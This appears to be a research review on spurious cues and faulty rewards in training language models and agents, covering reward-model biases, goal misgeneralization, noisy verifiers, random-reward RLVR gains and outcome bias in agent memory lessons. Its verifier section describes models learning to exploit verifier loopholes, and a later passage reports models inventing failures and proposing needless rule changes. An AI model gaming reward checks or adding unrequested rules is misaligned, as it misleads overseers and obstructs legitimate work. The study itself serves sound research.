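Reward models for language models can make similar errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five of them, including some of the best available. For each grade-school math question, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, one concise (171 words on average) and one wordy (477 words on average). An unbiased model should prefer the concise and wordy answers to the incorrect one equally often.

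Answer length affected all five models, but in different directions. The oldest chose correct answers at a high rate when they were wordy, but did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, penalized wordiness and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. The models also penalized expressions of doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with one.

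Reward models can favor style over quality. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than guessing when style and quality point to different answers.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activity for wordy answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activity h for each new answer:

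h_new = h − (p · h) p

This worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It worked less well for flattery and for a preference for particular language models' writing styles, which do not seem to correspond to a single direction.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. If these additions were independent, exactly one answer had the phrase in 68% of pairs, and that answer was the preferred one in 94% of those pairs. At test time, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answers, so it no longer indicated which answer was preferred.

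A standard reward model chose the right answer in 59.2% of test pairs, 11.4 points lower than one trained on the original data. In 42% of pairs under the new test conditions, only one answer contains the phrase. A model that always chose that answer, and did as well as before on the other pairs, would still score higher, at about 62%.

The same study proposes CausalRM, a method that lost only 1.7 points. It splits the model's internal description of an answer into two parts, calculates the reward from the first part only, and trains the second part to contain nothing that predicts preferences. This does not obviously exclude the planted phrase, which predicts preferences in the training data and could therefore end up in the first part. CausalRM also limits how much information the first part can carry, which may explain much of the benefit. An earlier method with such a limit but no split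 lost 4 points.

### When a learner picks up a cue

The size of the effect depends partly on how well the cue predicts success. *Spurious Tool Use* also varied the share of cued training questions that called for a search, with the answer-tag instruction as the cue. Needless searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, by about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and not at all at 70%. At 50%, where the cue was uninformative, they rose by 2.1 points, which suggests how much these results vary by chance. There seems to be a threshold between 70% and 80%, but this test used only one cue and one short training run per share, so the threshold may differ in other settings.

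If two features predict reward equally well, the learner may follow the one that is easier to detect. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Color and shape had both predicted the reward perfectly during training, so training on more of the same mazes could not have taught the agent which one the designers intended. It presumably followed color because its network detects color more readily.

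Cues that appear often may also be easier to learn from. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half the keys.

Experiences that contradict the cue can prevent the error, and sometimes a few are enough. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere at test time. But in a maze where the reward was near the upper right corner, agents kept relying on the corner until the reward could appear across quite a large area during training.

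Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a few training levels that contradict the cue may not stop an agent from learning to follow it. Suppose the reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and the cue and the goal are separated in a share α of the training levels. A policy that follows the cue perfectly loses at most 1 unit of reward in each of these levels and none in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, and training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this one. With contradictions in 2% of levels, the average loss is at most 0.02, but the same policy may lose far more once most levels contradict the cue. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so it is compatible with the CoinRun result.

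In their remedy, an adversary chooses the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. If the agent follows the cue instead of the goal, the adversary will keep choosing levels where the two conflict. A policy within ε of the best under this objective loses at most ε on average for any mix of levels. In grid-world experiments, current methods of this type were more reliable than training on a fixed mix, but they still sometimes failed. The approach also requires that the designers can create levels where the cue and the goal conflict, and that the reward in those levels is correct.

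### From planted cues to natural ones

Researchers can study a planted cue easily because they know what it is and can remove it without changing anything else. Natural cues are seldom so easy to isolate. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several misleading features that are correlated with each other and carry some information about quality. For example, the answers people prefer are more often long. Correcting for one feature can then shift the agent's efforts to another, which cannot happen in an experiment with only one cue.

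*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found large differences in length and style between the preferred and rejected answers in some training data generated by language models. Changing these features during training would show whether they cause poor performance, but the paper describes this as impractical for a large, varied dataset. The scoreboard in *Sonic the Hedgehog* was an unusually convenient natural cue because it stayed in one corner of the screen and researchers could cover it.

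Researchers can test natural cues in a finished reward model by editing the answers it scores. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites a preferred answer to make its formatting, length or tone more neutral while keeping its content the same. It then measures how much the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores changes, and whether the rejected answer now scores higher. This comes close to a test with planted cues if the rewriting leaves the content unchanged.

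Researchers also have to know which cues to test. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. On a benchmark with six types of tasks, the search rediscovered the known links with length and formatting without being told to look for them. For one type of task, none of its 95 candidate features passed the statistical test. The data may have contained no such cue, or may have contained one that the search could not describe.

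## Experiments that train language models on random or wrong rewards

Developers train language models in mathematics and programming with rewards from a program that marks each answer right or wrong. In the experiments with CoinRun and web searches, the rewards were correct and a misleading cue caused the error. Researchers have also trained language models on wrong or random rewards. Some of these models improved almost as much as with correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about why.

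### How a mark changes a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer, and a verifier gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final result with an answer key. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests.

In GRPO, the method from the web-search experiments, an answer's reward r determines its advantage over the group of answers to the same question:

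advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the passing answers more likely and every token in the failing answers less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

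### What marking errors do on average

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers and their errors. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2", and some language models acting as judges have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the probability that a right answer passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the probability that a wrong answer passes. Right answers then earn an average reward of TPR and wrong ones earn FPR, so the gap between them is

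J = TPR − FPR

If a share p of the model's answers is wrong, the average reward is

(1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR = TPR − pJ

A right answer therefore scores pJ above the average, and a wrong one scores (1 − p)J below it. The table shows four verifiers for a model that gets half its answers right.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Right answers compared with average | Wrong answers compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
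| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Imperfect | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The imperfect verifier still moves the model toward right answers, though less strongly than a perfect one would, even if most of the answers it rewards are wrong. If one answer in ten is right, and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then 9% of all answers are right and pass, while 27% are wrong and pass. Three quarters of the rewarded answers are wrong, but training still favors right answers because a right answer is three times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

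Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat GRPO as a bandit whose arms are different ways of answering. They show that the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong answers then changes at a rate of

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, nothing changes systematically, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In this model, marking errors affect how fast training works but not where it ends, as long as J stays positive and the model sometimes gives a right answer to begin with.

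The delay can still be long. If the verifier marks every answer correctly, σ shrinks as the model improves, which gives the few remaining failures more weight, and the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t². If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, σ does not shrink to zero, and the share of wrong answers falls only as 1/t.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted marks. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But slower learning can still lower final accuracy, because training runs end. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8% with clean marks. With J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6% when most were wrong answers marked right.

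### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation with J assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain keyword. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the keyword, J is 0.99, which is nearly perfect. But training makes the keyword more common, because answers with it always pass, while the others pass only when they are right, say 40% of the time. As the keyword spreads through the wrong answers, FPR rises toward 1 and J falls toward 0.

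Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues that confirm this. The model solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt when it was trained with a correct verifier, but only 0.6% when the verifier also passed wrong answers containing the word "python". When the verifier instead passed wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. If a trick worked only half of the time, the model did not come to use it widely, because it had too little advantage over answering normally.

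The table gives examples from the synthesis of errors that slow learning and errors that mislead it.

| Marking error | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversed marks on a random 40% of questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean marks |
| Rejection of right answers in an unexpected form | Slower early learning and a final score of 51.8, against 54.5 after repair |
| Answer key containing the model's own typical mistakes | Loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and 9.8 points with all of it wrong |
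| Program tests that miss some bugs | Higher training reward, but no change in accuracy on new problems |
| Judge that approves certain opening phrases | 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" |

Only the last of these is an error that the model could learn to reproduce for reward, and it destroyed the model's usefulness. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find the error and repeat it. A verifier's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to its accuracy during training, because the model's answers change. In one run that treated the model's own majority answer as correct, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. Agents that score their own runs before writing memories could have a similar problem.

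Random errors are not always harmless either. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed marks, although J was still 0.4.

### A gain of 21 points from coin tosses

In some experiments, the rewards contained no information about whether an answer was correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, for 300 steps with GRPO, replacing the correct rewards with several weaker kinds. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

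| An answer earned a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| It was right | 29.1 points |
| It matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 points |
| It put something in the box for the final result | 13.8 points |

Coin-toss rewards have a J of 0, so the bandit model predicts no systematic change. Rewarding only wrong answers makes J negative, which should have made the language model worse. To explain why it did not, Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the language model still had to state its result in a readable form to earn a reward.

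The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Qwen's developers had collected the model's training data before these problems existed.

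### Stronger habits

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

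To test whether code was a cause, they made the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. They also changed the reward for a filled-in box so that answers with Python received no reward, and the gain from this reward disappeared. But the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained after the same change, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

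It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant upward push behind committal behavior, so the average advantage of every kind of answer is zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far a token's probability can move before the model samples new answers. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, above-average rewards can no longer raise it, but below-average rewards can still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only above-average rewards still affect it.

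A token with a probability of 2% can easily pass its upper limit of 2.4%, but a token with a probability of 85% can never reach its limit of 102%. The limit therefore pushes down the probabilities of rare tokens but not common ones, so the model produces more of the outputs that were already common.

When the researchers removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably increased code use or improved the score. Some runs without clipping still did very well, and results varied widely between random seeds. The original paper did not identify the exact mechanism. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation and add that gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements".

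### Test questions the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set.

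They then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards led to unstable training without reliable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. These results match the prediction from the calculation with J. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because long arithmetic expressions also require different methods from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

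In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the model. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. As the model trained on wrong answers, it got better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both predictions got worse.

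Yan and colleagues traced the effect to layers 18 to 20, which they believe trigger the retrieval of stored answers. To test this, they selected problems that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. Restoring the original weights in part of these layers reduced accuracy on the selected MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on LiveMathBench problems stayed at 70%.

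This is good evidence that these layers matter more for the contaminated test, but it does not show that memory explains most of the gain. The original model scored 78% on the selected problems in this experiment, although it was supposed to have failed them. Many may have been selected because of chance or different test settings. In a later test, the researchers weakened the suspected neurons only when a detector recognized a likely memorized problem. The model then failed 19 of the 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems and still solved the other 109.

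### Entropy and model strength

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both clipping and memory as explanations. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This ratio is less decisive than it seems because, with random rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If clipping always pushed the same way, its total would catch up after 17², or about 290, updates. It could take much longer, since 17 is a lower bound.

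Chen and colleagues found that clipping instead reduces entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. Random rewards made the answers more uniform with clipping and more varied without it, though the score could improve even when the answers became more varied. More uniform answers help a model that is usually right but can harm one that is usually wrong, so entropy alone does not determine whether the score improves.

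Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less when the marks are random. If n of the G answers in a group are right, random marks cost the right answers an average advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of

n(G − n) / G

For a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half of the answers are right and 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less, and its training is more stable. However, the formula also gives 1.75 if only two answers are right. In every case, the loss equals the entire advantage that correct marks would have given the right answers. The argument can explain why strong models are not harmed much, but not why they improve.

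The experiments partly support the idea that a model's strength matters. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers improved with random rewards. In one run without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. A smaller Qwen mathematics model improved less. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against memorization as the explanation, but they also report that both the base model and the teacher of the Llama model show signs of having seen MATH-500.

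### The same coin tosses for different learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the answers' quality from the effect of the model that learns from them. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had started to add more specialized data. Each version answered newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to these answers and trained both versions on each set of answers, using the same rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

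| Source of answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. The number of rewarded wrong answers cannot explain this, because it was the same for both versions. The evidence from the earlier version's answers is weak, though. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run rose by 66.5 points and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

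Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. A slightly later version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems when the training prompts still contained instructions to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the result on a marked line. When the whole prompt was random, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained a problem to solve, so the model can only have become better at using something it had already learned.

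Mao and colleagues call the improvement that training can bring out of a model its reachability. They describe three stages in OLMo-2's development, based on average gains from correct and random rewards:

| Stage | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant (early in general training) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive (end of general training) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
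| Autodidactic (start of specialized training) | Large | 26.8 points |

Results varied widely in the last stage. Across twelve versions from the specialized training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Most of the 26.8-point average gain came from four of that version's eight runs.

The problems were new, so the model cannot have memorized their answers, but it may have seen many similar problems in the specialized data. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that random rewards may simply make the model more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

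### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | Main evidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens common habits | Shao and colleagues saw reliable gains only with clipping | Chen and colleagues often saw gains without it |
| Training retrieves memorized answers | Qwen completed more than half of MATH-500 from partial problems | OLMo-2 improved on newly generated problems |
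| Random marks do less damage to stronger models | A stronger Llama model improved more than a weaker Qwen model | Two learners differed with identical answers and rewards |
| Training brings out unused abilities | Random prompts helped only with task instructions | Gains varied widely between runs and between similar versions of one model |

Clipping could explain why the model's behavior changes when the rewards contain no information, while code, memorized answers and unused abilities could explain why that change raises a test score. Qwen might therefore have moved toward its usual answers because of clipping, and scored higher because those answers used code or came from memory.

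The two sets of experiments on clipping conflict directly. They used different prompts and software, and training without clipping gives very different results from one run to the next, so a few runs could easily support either conclusion. Gupta and Joshi, who compare the explanations based on clipping, contamination and model strength, consider the question open.

### What the model prefers and what researchers conclude

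When a coin toss decides the reward, using Python has no effect on it. Making the model answer with and without code would show this, because both kinds of answer would be rewarded half of the time. A policy that goes from using code in 65% of its answers to 95.6% has therefore acquired a false belief about the training reward. The same preference happens to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test, where its answers with code are right more often. It would hurt one OLMo-2 model, which used code in 98% of its answers. That model got 21% of its answers with code right, compared with 40% of those without.

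Such a preference can form without clipping. If a model uses code in half of its answers, those answers will sometimes get more than half of the rewards by chance, and the model will then use code more often. A shift away from code is equally likely, so the changes cancel out on average over many runs, but a single run can drift a long way. Chen and colleagues show that small random updates without clipping make a two-option policy less varied on average if each option has a probability between about 18% and 82%.

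Researchers make a different error if they see a higher score after training and credit the reward. Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. The training runs would have been equally likely to turn out the same way with a completely different answer key, so if the model improved, it did not learn the improvement from the rewards.

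A misleadingly low starting score can make this error worse. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat format greatly reduced its accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should be credited with better reasoning only if the trained model beats what the original can achieve with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

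Random rewards can also serve as a control, as a placebo does in medicine. In a comparison by Shao and colleagues, training on a single problem with a correct answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26 points, only 4.6 points more than training on rewards assigned by coin toss. Gupta and Joshi recommend using such controls, training models from several families, and testing them on problems newer than the models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

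## Randomised experiments on lessons written from lucky and unlucky runs

Training on random rewards changes a language model's weights. Agents with written memory keep their weights fixed and store lessons as text. People can read and edit these lessons, but luck affects them differently than it affects value estimates.

Suppose an export tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 recorded runs, or 84.2%. If the next run fails, the average falls only to 83.8%, because it still counts the earlier runs. A written lesson such as "switch tools if the export fails" doesn't weigh the failure against earlier runs in this way. Unless the lesson says how many runs it is based on, a later reader may trust it as much as one based on hundreds.

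*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a memory system that draws lessons from both successes and failures, and reports that it consistently improves performance. The system uses a different writing instruction for each outcome. After a failure, it prompts the model to work out why the run failed and write up to three lessons that would prevent such failures. The model has to write something even if the cause was bad luck, when there may be nothing to prevent.

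### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their result, success raised the rating by 0.70.

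Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said that results should not count.

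Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey compare it to drawing cards. If you don't know how many red cards a deck contains, you learn something from each draw, but you learn nothing new if you know the deck is ordinary and you return each card. A result can also be a clue to what the decision maker knew, so a fair test has to give the judge all of that information.

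### One decision, two assigned results

Nakayashiki applied this idea to agents, using the 256 simulated tasks, each with a better and a worse tool. Each task is a routine job, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and comes with a log of both tools' success rates.

The experiment had three steps. First, a script described a previous run in which an agent read the log and called either the better or the worse tool. Nakayashiki assigned each run a success or a temporary error. Second, a model wrote a lesson from the run, using lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank. Third, a new session of the same model, the reader, received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first.

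The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same decision with the opposite result, or a true but irrelevant note. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one, averaged over 11 models.

| Memory item | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
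| Irrelevant note | 0.1% | 0.4% |

In normal use, an agent reads the lesson from the run that actually happened. A failure instead of a success then raises the rate from 0.1% to 11.6%. With the irrelevant note, the news of the failure alone raises it from 0.1% to 0.4%. The interaction is the difference between these two increases:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

Nakayashiki reports a difference of +0.112 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.126). Chance decided the result, and readers with different memory items had the same log, so the lesson must have caused the difference. However, the lesson had this effect only together with the reported failure. No memory item simply repeated that the tool had failed, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

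The immediate harm is small. With tools that succeed in 84% and 60% of runs, the better tool fails in 16% of runs, and each mistaken switch lowers the next run's chance of success by 24 percentage points. An 11.6% switching rate then causes about 4 extra failures per 1,000 runs. The harm could be greater if the lesson stays in memory and misleads the agent in later runs too.

### Good advice in the wrong place

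Some of the lessons that misled readers contained sensible advice. In a backup task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. The reader of this lesson applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked a tool with 196 successes in 365 runs over one with 309, even though it noted in its stated reason that failures were independent.

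After one failure, Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a rule against relying on the historical success rate, which was the best evidence available. It called the rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". In another task, however, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one failure in eight runs was normal and that later runs should keep using the better tool.

Nakayashiki did not count how often lessons took each form, so it is unclear whether the writing or the reading causes more of the errors. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) looks for lessons that help with similar tasks but do harm just outside their proper scope, and rewrites them to state explicitly when they apply. This may not always be enough, since Qwen's lesson already included the words "in the same run" and its reader still misapplied it.

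### When switching is an error

In half of the tasks, the log stated that failures were independent, which makes switching to the worse tool a clear error. The interaction was +0.042 in these tasks and +0.181 in the others, so most of the effect came from tasks where the log left open whether failures were independent. Nakayashiki treats this split as descriptive because it compares different sets of tasks.

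Without the statement, a reader might suspect that the tool is still broken, a version of the dilemma that any learner faces when rewards may change. Suppose there is a probability f that the fault persists and the tool will fail again, and that otherwise the tool works as usual. With success rates of 84.2% and 60.4%, switching is better if

(1 − f) × 84.2 < 60.4

which means that f must be above about 28%. The log gives only totals, so the reader cannot check whether past failures came in streaks. But it also describes the record as stable for months and both tools as operational today, which makes a lasting fault less likely.

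Readers with the irrelevant note had the same grounds for suspicion and hardly ever switched. The lesson made the difference, although it added no observations to those in the log and the report of the last run. The prompt told readers only that their memory came from earlier runs, so they could reasonably have assumed that the lesson reflected more experience than it did.

### Lucky successes

When the previous run had succeeded by luck with the worse tool, readers chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The interaction was +0.002 (interval −0.001 to 0.005).

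Bad luck may have had a much larger effect because the writing instruction for failures implies that something needs fixing. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, found a similar problem in models that propose changes to an agent's prompts and safety checks. They gave the models only runs without violations, so the right response was to change nothing. When the models made a single proposal, they invented failures only if three conditions were all present: a pattern that looked like a rule, an open-ended set of rules, and an instruction that presupposed failures.

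Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, and the scripted runs also differed in whether the agent explained its choice. The agent that chose the better tool cited the tool's reliability, while the agent that chose the worse tool gave no reason.

Lessons from lucky successes may still be unsafe, because every reader had a log that showed which tool was better. An agent trying two new tools would have no such log, and might know only that one of them had worked. Even with the log, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks after reading the lesson and in none after reading the irrelevant note.

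*Hippo* (2026) describes a lesson that was not based on a sound procedure and seems to have caused repeated failures. The task was to find a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, and the accepted answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and the lesson advised returning "N/A" if no project had enough stars. Agents then used the lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A", although the correct answers named projects. All eight attempts at each task failed.

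The developers later excluded lucky successes and hid the accepted answer from the model that wrote the lessons. The new lesson explained how to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts at the same tasks succeeded. The developers made both changes at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

### Different models and different instructions

Nakayashiki also tested two other writing instructions. The first added a note to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

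| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, added note | Lesson, neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
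| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. One of its lessons did not describe the original decision as wrong but still contained advice for later agents to switch tools immediately after a certain type of error, which suggests why the added note can fail. The neutral instruction worked better on average, but it changed two things at once, so either could be responsible.

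Each model read only its own lessons, so the table does not show whether the models differ in how they write lessons or in how they read them. Having one model read another's lessons would help separate the two.

Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would not have identified the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote from chance failures, but readers of those lessons never switched. Grok 4.7 named it in none of its lessons from chance failures, yet readers of those lessons switched in 10.5% of cases.

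A security test could also miss the problem. In another version, the memory item was an order to call the worse tool first, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times, but lessons from chance failures misled both models.

The better tool stayed better in every task, so the experiment could not show whether the new instructions also stop agents from learning about real faults. Lessons from failures can be valuable. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. But when agents stored lessons without the evidence behind them, the paper's measure of regression was highest with failed runs alone, at 9.3% and 9.4% on two benchmarks. The paper recommends keeping the original run with the lesson so that agents can check it.

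### What scripted runs leave out

Nakayashiki tested one lesson read once, while real agents may accumulate many lessons and have to choose which to use. The tasks were artificial, and readers had to name one of two tools. Grok 4.7's lesson was to check the system's current state before choosing, which its reader could not do. An agent that could check might have kept the better tool.

Scripts can also change how agents behave. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience was out of date. They succeeded in 46% of runs when they had done the earlier task themselves, and in 88% when the researchers had scripted that task and included a step that checked the result. Without that step in the script, the success rate was 58%. The agents copied the step, and 84% checked their own work, compared with 30% when they had done the earlier task themselves. Nakayashiki's readers saw a lesson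 rather than a full history, so these figures do not show whether 11.6% is too high or too low for real agents.

### Accurate records that mislead

An agent can also form false beliefs from its memory without any unlucky runs, if the records share a confounder. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) looked for spurious correlations in four datasets, covering household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping, and found 21,972 pairs of variables that were correlated although neither caused the other. It placed records with these correlations in agents' memories.

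In the household tasks, for example, agents that visited the fridge first were more likely to succeed. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.03 when the researchers held the type of task constant. Agents visited the fridge early in tasks that involved cooling something, and they often succeeded at these tasks.

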